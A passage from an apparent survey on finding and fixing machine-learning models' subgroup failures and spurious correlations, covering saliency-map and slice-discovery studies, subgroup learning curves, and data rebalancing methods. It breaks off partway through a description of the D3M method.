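In these experiments the researchers knew which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the developer does not. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs, and added a signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one chosen class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images of other classes changed its answer to the chosen class more than 85% of the time. A sound model did this less than 10% of the time for every signal.

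They used three measures, one of which has a variant, to compare the maps. These are the similarity scores for input-gradient maps when the signal was a tag:

| Measure | Map being judged | Map for comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model, image with tag | Ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model, image without tag | Sound model, same image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
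| False alarm | Sound model, image with tag | Faulty model, same image | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| False alarm (variant) | Sound model, image with tag | Ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

A high score is good for a known signal, because it means the map highlights the tag the model relies on, but bad on the other measures. If a faulty model and a sound one produce similar maps for images without the tag, a developer who has only those images gets no warning. If they produce similar maps for images with the tag, the developer may blame a tag that the model ignores.

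The false alarms are the most worrying result. On the dog photos, the sound model's maps resembled the ideal map of the tag slightly more than the faulty model's did (0.76 compared with 0.71). This may be because a tag has sharp edges, which tend to stand out in these maps whether or not the model relies on them. Editing the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would expose such a false alarm, because pasting the tag onto other photos would rarely change a sound model's answer.

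The cause-for-concern scores are fairly low, so the two models' maps differed on images without the tag. However, a developer rarely has a sound version of the model to compare against, and a difference between two maps doesn't necessarily point to the missing tag. None of the saliency methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even on images that contained the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested influence functions and TCAV, a method that measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user has defined with example images. TCAV was less prone to false alarms and detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did not detect the blur. When the model was faulty, influence functions gave high ranks to more training images with the signal, but a user would have to know the signal and choose a suitable test image to interpret this. Both methods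 are therefore more useful for checking a suspected signal than for finding an unknown one.

Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning they would definitely recommend the model. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals and gave the other no warning. The table gives the median ratings.

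| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. Their median rating of it was a point lower with an explanation than without one, which suggests some unease, but those who saw influential training images doubted the sound model just as much. With a warning, only the people using TCAV rejected the faulty model. An ordinary developer investigating an unexplained failure has no such warning.

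### Guessing what a slice has in common

Slices might be easier to interpret, because they show many failures together. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could tell from a slice where a model did badly. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photos and chose five: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, 60 in all.

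The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning or computer vision. Each looked at the top 20 images in 12 slices. For each slice, they described a group on which the network did badly and marked the images that matched the description. In total they wrote 180 hypotheses, such as that the network often missed broccoli on pizza. Three people saw each slice, without knowing which method had produced it.

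To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, to search for more images fitting the description. They confirmed the matches by hand, without seeing whether the network had classified the images correctly. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 percentage points below accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses. Among those tested, 73% of the hypotheses based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

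These percentages depend on how the researchers chose the images for the check. The network recognised 88% of the broccoli in the 100 photos that CLIP rated most typical, but only 58% of the broccoli in the full test set. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in two other ways:

| Source of the images shown | Comparison with typical photos | Comparison with all photos of the object | All photos, with a different search method |
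|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The order is the same in every column, which is good evidence that Domino helps. The exact success rate is much less certain. Even a correct hypothesis shows only where the network fails, so the share of hypotheses that correctly identified a gap in the training data could be much lower.

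In this experiment, slices whose images clearly had something in common were no more reliable, though developers would naturally trust them more. Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 images, compared with about 9 for random errors. But the number of matching images had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

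The three viewers also often disagreed. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than students looking at photos of giraffes, because expertise could help them recognise what matters. But a developer working alone wouldn't find out that colleagues would have blamed a different cause.

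### How selecting errors makes a group look worse

Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherent slices mislead people into mistaking a selection of errors for the whole group, as in Plumb and colleagues' zebra example. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the algorithm favours errors.

Suppose a model recognises 800 of 1,000 photos of trains, including 160 of the 200 that show trains at stations. Its accuracy is 80% both overall and at stations. The algorithm returns a slice of 20 station photos, 16 of which the model got wrong. A viewer sees that every photo shows a station and that accuracy is 20%, and concludes that the model can't recognise trains at stations.

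In general, let a be the model's true accuracy on a group, and suppose the algorithm is w times as likely to select an error from it as a correct answer. The expected accuracy in the slice is then

a / (a + w(1 − a)).

In the example, the algorithm selected 16 of 40 errors but only 4 of 160 correct answers, so w is 0.4/0.025 = 16 and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.8/(0.8 + 3.2) = 20% in the slice. If the model's true accuracy on the group were 50%, its accuracy in the slice would be about 6%. The viewer would then see about one correct answer among 20 photos instead of four, and would probably draw the same conclusion in both cases.

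If the training data has a similar mix, only a fifth of its photos of trains would show stations, so counting them could seem to confirm the mistake.

Choosing the worst of many groups can mislead even if the algorithm returns whole groups. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 25 groups of 20 images, the chance that at least one group will show an accuracy of 60% or less is 56%. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues likewise warn in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) that clusters can overfit to a few mistakes, especially if the test set is small or the model makes few errors.

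Testing the description on new images guards against both mistakes, provided the developer collects the images without looking at the model's answers. With 40 new photos of trains at stations, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a rate of 80% from 20% but not from 70%. Johnson and colleagues also recommend showing people images that contradict their hypothesis, such as photos in which the model recognised a train at a station.

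### Descriptions written by language models

Having a machine describe the images instead of a person saves some work, but its descriptions still need to be checked. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) found that Domino's automatic descriptions often did not match the images. One included coast guards, though no photo in the slice showed any. For a set of faces where race was behind the errors, the descriptions omitted race. Gao and colleagues also found some of Domino's descriptions nonsensical.

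More recent methods use language models to propose explanations. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) first translates a classifier's representations into those of a model that handles both images and text. Within a class, it averages the translated representations of the images the classifier got right and subtracts the average for those it got wrong. It then retrieves the sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports, and GPT-4o uses them to suggest what the classifier might depend on. For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, the same drains that Olesen and colleagues had found by comparing slices. This result is useful, but the case was fairly easy because reports on pneumothorax often mention the tubes and the shortcut was already well known.

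LADDER tests each suggestion by checking whether the error rate is higher on images that seem to lack the suggested attribute. The test is partly circular because LADDER retrieves sentences that are more similar, on average, to the images the classifier got right. Images less similar to those sentences will therefore tend to be ones it got wrong, whether or not they show a tube. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the slices with known attributes and found LADDER more precise than Domino, but a developer facing an unknown fault would need someone to label the attribute in new images before making that comparison.

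In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take more account of false explanations. They point out that a high error rate in a group may come from noise or from a model wrongly matching images to a description. In their method, a language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle at night", and a second model scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits. The method accepts a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises. On their benchmark, the ten best matches had a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method.

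This is a better test than a high error rate alone, but the standard version measures the trend in many overlapping windows and keeps the steepest. Windows can contain as few as five objects, so chance could easily produce a steep trend. A stricter variant requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. The benchmark was also easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues corrected all the model's answers outside the groups chosen by experts. That removed most of the unrelated errors that might have led to a false explanation.

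*UNMASK* (2026) describes a check for text classifiers that starts from a proposed explanation rather than from errors. Suppose a language model suggests that a classifier treats the word "refund" as a sign of a negative review. The method finds positive reviews that contain the word and tests whether the classifier labels them negative more often than when the word is absent. But the test uses training examples, so a classifier that has memorised the exceptions could pass it and still rely on the word in new reviews.

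Language models may also struggle to propose the right explanation. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested AI agents and other methods on datasets with planted relationships. All of them had difficulty recovering relationships that held only within a subpopulation, which is the form that explanations of a subgroup's failure often take. They did much better on features derived from other features, where the stronger methods found 58–84%.

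### What recent user studies measured

User studies from 2025 and 2026 seldom test whether people can find an unknown fault, and several measure how much people like an explanation. In *AIM* (2025), 107 participants preferred the new model's heat maps in 70.7% of comparisons. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the model. Four practitioners compared slice discovery tools for *HiBug2* (2025). Johnson and colleagues' results give reason to doubt such ratings. Their participants found slices from both algorithms easier to describe, but only Domino's slices led to significantly more correct hypotheses.

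Other studies set tasks with a known answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people tried to identify which object a heat map focused on. This tested whether they could read the map, but not whether the map revealed a fault. For *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers rated how well machine-written reports reflected the presence or absence of a planted gender bias. This is closer to finding the cause of a failure, but the workers knew from the question which fault to consider. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six graduate students marked concepts that a model should not use, so that the researchers could remove them and retrain the model. The students also knew they were looking for misleading concepts.

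The older study by Gao and colleagues is still among the most informative, because its participants searched for real failures in strong models. A person using the study's tool, AdaVision, describes a group of images in words and marks the model's mistakes among the matches retrieved from a collection of five billion. AdaVision then finds images similar to those mistakes, while GPT-3 suggests other groups to try. The 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a plain search, including failures on stop signs partly hidden by snow. The groups they found had failure rates two to three times as high as those of the groups found by Domino.

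Searching for images similar to past mistakes can exaggerate a group's failure rate in the same way a slice does. But Gao and colleagues trained one of the models further on the failures participants found. Its accuracy on new images from the same groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss on its original test. People can therefore find groups where more data helps, if they can test their guesses as they go.

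## When more data from a subgroup helps that subgroup

In a study by Gao and colleagues, training a model on the failures that participants found raised its accuracy on those kinds of images by almost 19 percentage points. In other experiments, adding cases from a subgroup did not improve performance on that subgroup. Whether extra cases help depends largely on how much a model can already learn about the subgroup from other groups' data.

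### A learning curve with two sample sizes

Chen and colleagues' learning curve used only the number of cases from the subgroup itself. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for the rest of the data:

error ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ.

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the subgroup and n is the total number from all subgroups. The first term is error that shrinks only with more cases from the subgroup itself, while the second shrinks with more cases from any subgroup. As before, δ is the floor. The constants σ and τ set the size of the first two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink.

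If a developer trains a separate model for each subgroup, τ is zero because data from other subgroups don't affect the model. If the same rule holds for every subgroup and the model learns it as one rule, σ is zero and only the total amount of data matters. Many cases fall in between. Suppose two groups of patients respond to a drug dose in the same way but start from different blood pressures. Data from both groups help to estimate the response, but only a group's own data help to estimate its starting blood pressure.

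The first term falls steeply at first and then flattens. In this invented example, σ² is 1, p is 0.5 and the total stays at 10,000 cases:

| Subgroup's share of the data | Cases from the subgroup | First term |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1.0% |

Raising the share from 1% to 10% cuts the subgroup's error by almost 7 percentage points, while raising it from 50% to 100% cuts it by only 0.4. The other two terms don't change because the total stays the same.

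Because the early cases are worth so much, even a developer who cares only about average error should usually give small groups more than their natural share. If a subgroup makes up a fraction γ of the population and p is the same for every subgroup, Rolf and colleagues show that its best share of the training data is proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

For two groups with equal σ that make up 10% and 90% of the population, p = 1 gives a data ratio of √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3. The smaller group should therefore get 25% of the data.

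Rolf and colleagues tested how the mix of subgroups in the training data affects error on five datasets, keeping the total amount of training data fixed for each. In one, a network classified objects in photos as moving by air or by land, and the subgroups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training photos. On a skin lesion dataset, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Between such extremes, overall error hardly changed, while the error on each subgroup could change considerably. A developer can therefore often help one subgroup without raising overall error much.

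The fitted curves differed widely between datasets. For the photos, τ was practically zero, so the network learned almost nothing about animals from pictures of vehicles. Ten times as many animal photos would cut the error on animals by about two-thirds. In a census dataset used to predict income, ten times as many women would reduce the first term for women by only 4%. These estimates are rough, since quite different constants can fit the same results.

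Rolf and colleagues also tried using the curve to plan a dataset. They fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy, then calculated which mix would minimise the error on whichever genre did worse. Over ten trials, the calculated mixes did better on average than an equal split or the genres' natural shares, and overall error was no higher. But the calculation was unstable for datasets much larger than the pilot. The recommended share for one genre never exceeded 4% for 5,000 new reviews, but for 40,000 it ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

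### Changing the mix in four datasets

Alloula and colleagues compared many more subgroups and found that the mix of training data hardly mattered for many of them. They used handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, photos of skin lesions, and online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not. They first trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then trained it further, or "fine-tuned" it, on another part. They made 11 equally large versions of this second part, with a subgroup's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and fine-tuned nine models on each version.

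The table shows the slopes of accuracy against share, averaged over the two subgroups that each attribute defines. A slope of 0.1 again means about 10 percentage points.

| Dataset | Attribute | Slope, whole network fine-tuned | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the photo | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |
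| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Comments | Mention of race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.003 | −0.002 |

The random split serves as a control because its true slope should be zero. In the skin dataset the measured slope was −0.010, so a slope of that size is little evidence of an effect. For the chest X-rays, a model fine-tuned without images of women was almost as accurate on women as one fine-tuned only on images of women. However, the first stage of training included women for both models, which would reduce the difference.

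Alloula and colleagues tested three common beliefs about which subgroups benefit from a larger share of the data: those that were rare in the first stage of training, those on which the model initially did badly, and those in which one label is much more common than the other. None of these traits predicted the benefit in every dataset. For example, only about a fifth of the X-rays were of patients with support devices, yet increasing their share did not reduce the model's loss on them.

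However, the evidence against the three beliefs is weaker than it sounds. In the comments dataset, the benefit correlated strongly with both initial accuracy (0.93) and label imbalance (−0.95). Subgroups with lower initial accuracy gained more, as a developer would expect. The dataset had only 12 subgroups, too few to tell which of several related properties was responsible.

### Distance between subgroups as a predictor

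Alloula and colleagues propose a different predictor, the distance between subgroups in the model's representations before fine-tuning. Under their latent separation hypothesis, a subgroup's share of the training data has a larger effect when the subgroups are farther apart. If X-rays of men and women with the same disease have similar representations, a model can learn most of what it needs for the women's X-rays from the men's. Front and side views of the chest look so different that the model has to learn each view separately.

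They measure the distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They compare only cases with the same label, so that a difference in disease rates does not count as a difference in representation.

Suppose this distance is at most ε for each label. Take two classifiers that share the same representations but whose last layers learned from different mixes of subgroups. Write A′ and A″ for their overall accuracies, and A′(g) and A″(g) for their accuracies on subgroup g. The theorem states that

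|A′(g) − A″(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A′ − A″|.

The proof uses the fact that a last layer only divides the space of representations into regions, one for each answer. The share of a subgroup's sick patients who fall in the "sick" region can differ by at most ε from the share of all sick patients who do, and the same is true of healthy patients. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for the two labels, so each classifier's accuracy on the subgroup is within ε of its overall accuracy. The gap between the two classifiers' accuracies on the subgroup can therefore exceed the gap between their overall accuracies by at most 2ε. If ε is 0.03 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.01, changing the mix can alter accuracy on the subgroup by at most 7 percentage points.

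The theorem assumes that fine-tuning leaves the representations unchanged, which is true when it updates only the last layer. The theorem also gives an upper bound but no lower bound, so two subgroups can be far apart and still not need separate data.

The experiments also measure a slightly different distance from the one in the theorem. Alloula and colleagues compare the subgroups on one number in the representation at a time and average the results. Suppose two of those numbers always have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women, with plus and minus equally common. Each number on its own has the same distribution in both groups, although the groups never overlap. The measured distance can still be a useful predictor, but it does not guarantee the ceiling.

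On the coloured digits, where the task was to tell odd from even, the distance between groups predicted well whether a group's share of the training data affected its accuracy. The distance between digits below five and the rest was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. Accuracy on either range of digits dropped sharply when its share approached zero, while the share of each colour made little difference. The colour groups and the range groups had the same sizes, label balance and initial accuracy, so none of the three common beliefs could explain the result.

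On the other datasets, subgroups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to the mix. When training could change the whole network, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Each dataset had only 5 to 11 attributes, so a correlation of 0.33 is very weak evidence.

To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty that pulled together its representations of front and side views with the same label. They then measured the effect of the mix for five attributes. The distance fell by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have made the model discard details it needed for one of the views. If so, more images of that view would no longer help because the model could not use them. The experiment supports the hypothesis but does not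 provide a method for making a model fairer.

Alloula and colleagues measured the distances between subgroups in two large radiology models, each trained on over a million images, before any fine-tuning. Subgroups that differed in imaging attributes, such as the view, were farthest apart, followed by those that differed in age, ethnicity and sex. The researchers therefore predicted that balancing the data by imaging attributes would matter most. As predicted, balancing by view or type of scanner raised average subgroup accuracy by 2–3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

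A small distance could still be falsely reassuring. A model that has seen few cases of some kind may never have learned the features that distinguish them. Li, Lu and colleagues' network, for example, gave dogs and cats similar representations. Retraining the last layer cannot supply those features. In the comments dataset, where only 3% of comments mentioned sexual orientation, a larger share of such comments did not improve accuracy when only the last layer could change, but the slope was 0.094 when the whole network could change.

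### Adding patients from other hospitals

In these experiments the extra cases came from the same collection as the original ones, but developers often have to get extra cases from elsewhere. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* describes an attempt to do this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals, each with more than 2,000 patients.

For each hospital, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital and trained again. In a second experiment, they added only patients of one ethnic group from another hospital, up to 1,000. This let them test two simple strategies, choosing the hospital that would most increase a group's share of the data and choosing the one with the most patients from the group.

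Neither strategy reliably improved accuracy for the group, and neither did choosing the hospital whose patients were hardest for a classifier to tell apart from the test patients. Results were similar for logistic regression and a model built from decision trees. With an LSTM, a network that reads a patient's records in sequence, all three strategies were associated with higher accuracy for Black patients, but not consistently for other groups. This may be chance, since the researchers tested many combinations, or the more complex model may have learned more from the added patients.

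The negative result is less conclusive because the numbers were small, and a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. At one hospital, adding patients from any source raised overall accuracy but nearly always lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". They made up about 5% of that hospital's patients, or about 20 of the 400 in a test set, so getting one more of them wrong lowered the group's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The researchers averaged over five splits of the data, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. In a second dataset, where they treated the admission types at one hospital as separate sources, some additions consisted of as few as 16 patients.

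The researchers had more success with differences in outcome rates. They define a group's mean discrepancy as the difference between the share of its patients the model predicts will have the outcome and the share who do. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for the group are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 85%. Adding patients from a hospital with a much higher death rate could cause this overprediction, even if every added patient belonged to that group.

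Changes in mean discrepancy were associated with changes in accuracy for the minority groups, partly because both quantities are calculated from the same predictions and outcomes. The study proposes adding the source that most reduces the discrepancy, but a developer can only find that source by training a model with each candidate and testing it on labelled patients. At that point, the developer could compare the accuracies directly. Comparing the hospitals' outcome rates before training would be quicker, though the study doesn't test how well that works.

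The choice of hospital seemed to matter a lot. On average, the best addition raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, the median addition raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. The researchers picked the best and worst hospitals after seeing the results, so some of that range is due to chance. They also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs. Calibration changed the effect of the worst addition for white patients from a 3.4-point loss to a 1.2-point gain, but for Black patients the loss grew from 4.1 points to 5.9. The adjustment used only 200 held-out patients, few of whom would have come from the smaller groups.

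### Writing examples for missing features

For language models, a developer can have another model write the missing examples. The difficulty is to decide what to ask for. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use a sparse autoencoder to draw up the list:

1. Train the autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, to get 65,536 features.
2. Show another language model the ten text fragments that most activate each feature, and ask it to describe the feature and judge its relevance to the task.
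3. Find the relevant features that are active somewhere in a reference collection but nowhere in the starting data.
4. Ask a language model to write examples of each missing feature, and keep those that activate it strongly enough.

One task was to detect toxic messages, defined here as requests with harmful intent. The method found 214 missing features, including one for questions about cheating on exams. Li and colleagues kept 200 of the generated examples. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a classifier ranks toxic messages above the rest. Guessing would score about 7 out of 100 on their test. The new examples raised the score from 39.0 to 62.6.

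Several controls help to explain the gain. Seven other ways of generating data scored between 44.2 and 58.8 with the same number of examples, so quantity alone was not responsible. When Li and colleagues kept the number at 200 but covered more of the missing features, the score rose. They also tried other ways of choosing what to generate:

| Basis for the new examples | Score |
|---|---|
| No new examples | 39.0 |
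| Sparsely covered clusters of ordinary representations | 45.6 |
| Randomly chosen autoencoder features | 50.6 |
| Missing features relevant to the task | 62.6 |

The comparison with random features is the most informative, but it changes two things at once. A random feature may already be present in the data, and it may have nothing to do with toxicity. One feature in the autoencoder, for instance, responds to the word "According". Showing that absence matters would require a control with features that are relevant to toxicity and already well covered. Without that control, the gain might come from having a varied set of relevant examples, whether or not the starting data lacked them.

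The labels also mattered less than one might expect. When Li and colleagues replaced a fifth of the feature descriptions with descriptions of other features, the score fell only to 58.9, so the method evidently still works when many of the requests are wrong.

The score covers the whole test set, so it doesn't show whether examples about cheating reduced errors on messages about cheating. A developer would need to know this to confirm that each missing feature is a gap. The list of missing features also describes the data more than any one model's weaknesses. Features taken from Llama produced larger gains for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model from another company, than Qwen's own features did. Like any list of autoencoder features, the list omits concepts the model never learned and anything absent from the reference collection.

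Gains on harder tasks were small. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points across three models. On a programming test, one model didn't improve and the others gained at most 1.5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on several layers working together, which features from a single layer cannot capture.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments started at different points on the learning curve. In the invented example above, a researcher who varied the subgroup's share between 1% and 10% would conclude that the mix matters, but would conclude the opposite after varying it between 50% and 100%. Larrazabal and colleagues saw both results in the same X-rays, depending on each sex's initial share. Alloula and colleagues likewise found that the loss changed about twice as fast, on average,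 in the first and last tenths of the range as across the whole range.

Slopes at a fixed total also don't show what happens when new cases are added to the data instead of replacing others. A subgroup with a slope of zero can still have a training-data gap if more of its cases would reduce its errors, but the developer could fill that gap with whichever cases are easiest to collect, from any subgroup.

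The learning curve assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, and data from elsewhere can break that assumption. In Rolf and colleagues' skin-lesion data, leaving out one study, whose 7,401 images were all benign, raised AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. The hospitals in the intensive-care study also differed in many ways, so the study's results are compatible with a real shortage of patients from some groups that adding patients from another hospital did not fix.

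The latent separation hypothesis helps explain why the first term of the curve is large for some subgroups and negligible for others. It also suggests that developers often count their data by the wrong attributes. They tend to have records of sex, age and race, but in Alloula and colleagues' X-rays the view and the scanner mattered more, and in the skin photos the source mattered most. Sex still had a slope of 0.058 in the skin photos, so a developer can't rule out demographic gaps based on results from another dataset.

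## How rebalancing fixes are validated

New cases are expensive to collect, so developers often try to repair a failure by changing how much each subgroup counts in their existing data. Researchers usually judge such repairs by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. A rise in this figure means the model has improved on that subgroup, but the improvement can have causes unrelated to the suspected gap.

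### Three ways to rebalance

Subsampling discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. In Waterbirds, where the smallest of the four groups has 56 images, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws equally often from each group during training, so it draws each image in the smallest group about 62 times as often as each image in the largest.

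Reweighting and subsampling aim for the same balance but can produce different models. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2021) gives the example of a logistic regression that can separate its training classes perfectly. With enough training, its boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Only the position of those examples matters, so reweighting them doesn't affect where the boundary settles, but deleting some of them can. Large networks behaved similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models trained without early stopping or strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for reweighting and by 1.5 for subsampling.

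The third method, last-layer retraining, relies on the surprising finding that a network can learn the features it needs even from unbalanced data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared against its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, that accuracy rose to 94.0%, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on balanced data. The network had learned to recognise the birds without seeing any of them against an unusual background, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

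Last-layer retraining replaces the last layer of a trained network with one fitted to a small, balanced set of held-out images. On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. However, it can't recover features that the network never learned. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training and much simpler than the real feature, and the new layer could not compensate. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. They got better results by fitting the new classifier to features from all layers.

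### Subgroup labels and the choice of model

Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with two specialised methods. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second one on data that repeats the examples the first model got wrong several times over. Group DRO, which Bissoto and colleagues used for pacemakers, gives more weight during training to whichever subgroups have the highest loss. The comparison covered two image and two text benchmarks, with 50 random combinations of settings per method and five runs of each. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks. The last column shows how far worst-group accuracy fell when the researchers chose among the trained models by average accuracy, which requires no subgroup labels.

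| Method | Subgroup labels in training | Worst-group accuracy | Fall if average accuracy decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 15.6 points |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 19.7 points |
| Reweighting by class | No | 76.2% | 13.1 points |
| Subsampling by class | No | 69.6% | 24.4 points |
| Reweighting by subgroup | Yes | 78.4% | 17.2 points |
| Subsampling by subgroup | Yes | 78.8% | 10.4 points |
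| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 14.9 points |

Simple balancing did about as well as the specialised methods. Group DRO leads, but without MultiNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence contradicts another, subsampling by subgroup would be slightly ahead. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" make a contradiction more likely, but few sentences contain them. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much data to correct such a mild shortcut.

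The last column matters more for assessing a repair. Using subgroup labels in training added at most 7 points to ordinary training, while choosing the model without them lowered the score by 10 to 24. A repair that needs no subgroup labels in training may therefore still depend on them for choosing the model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that every method in its comparison, including those that train without subgroup labels, used worst-group accuracy to select the final model, so somebody had already identified the failing subgroup. Where nobody has, Yang and colleagues use accuracy on the worst class instead, which can miss a failure confined to part of a class.

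The data used for a repair can also contribute to the improvement. Earlier studies found that retraining a model's last layer on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy even when that data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of minority to majority cases in both sets while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining generally helped only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

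Two methods known for working without subgroup labels improve subgroup balance indirectly. One method's published results depended partly on Waterbirds' validation set, which is better balanced than its training set. The other weights each held-out case in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the first model gave to the correct answer and γ sets how steeply the weight falls as p rises. This gives more weight to cases the first model got wrong, many of which belong to minority groups.

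The best counterexample is a method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). It reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without subgroup labels for training or choosing the model, compared with 90.9% with them. The paper attributes this to validation data representative of the test data. But Waterbirds has such validation data because its creators knew about the backgrounds. A developer with an unexplained failure will often have validation data with the same gaps as the training data.

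Even with correct labels, a few minority cases are a poor basis for choosing a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found only a fragile link between validation and test results on one dataset. When the labels came from SpRAy, which clusters saliency maps, choosing a model by its validation results was little better than picking one at random. Repairs with fewer settings to tune were less affected, because fewer candidates could fit the minority cases by chance. In *ShakyPrepend* (2026), choosing settings by worst-group loss worked well with 26,000 training examples, but with 260 it could produce worse results for the worst group than choosing by overall loss.

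### D3M: removing the examples that do harm

Balancing treats all members of a large subgroup as interchangeable. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, instead used training data attribution to decide which examples to discard. Their method, D3M, has four steps:

1. Use TRAK to estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's margin on each validation case.
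2. Average these scores within each validation subgroup, so that every training example has one score per subgroup.
3. Combine the subgroup scores into a single one, giving more weight to subgroups with a high loss.
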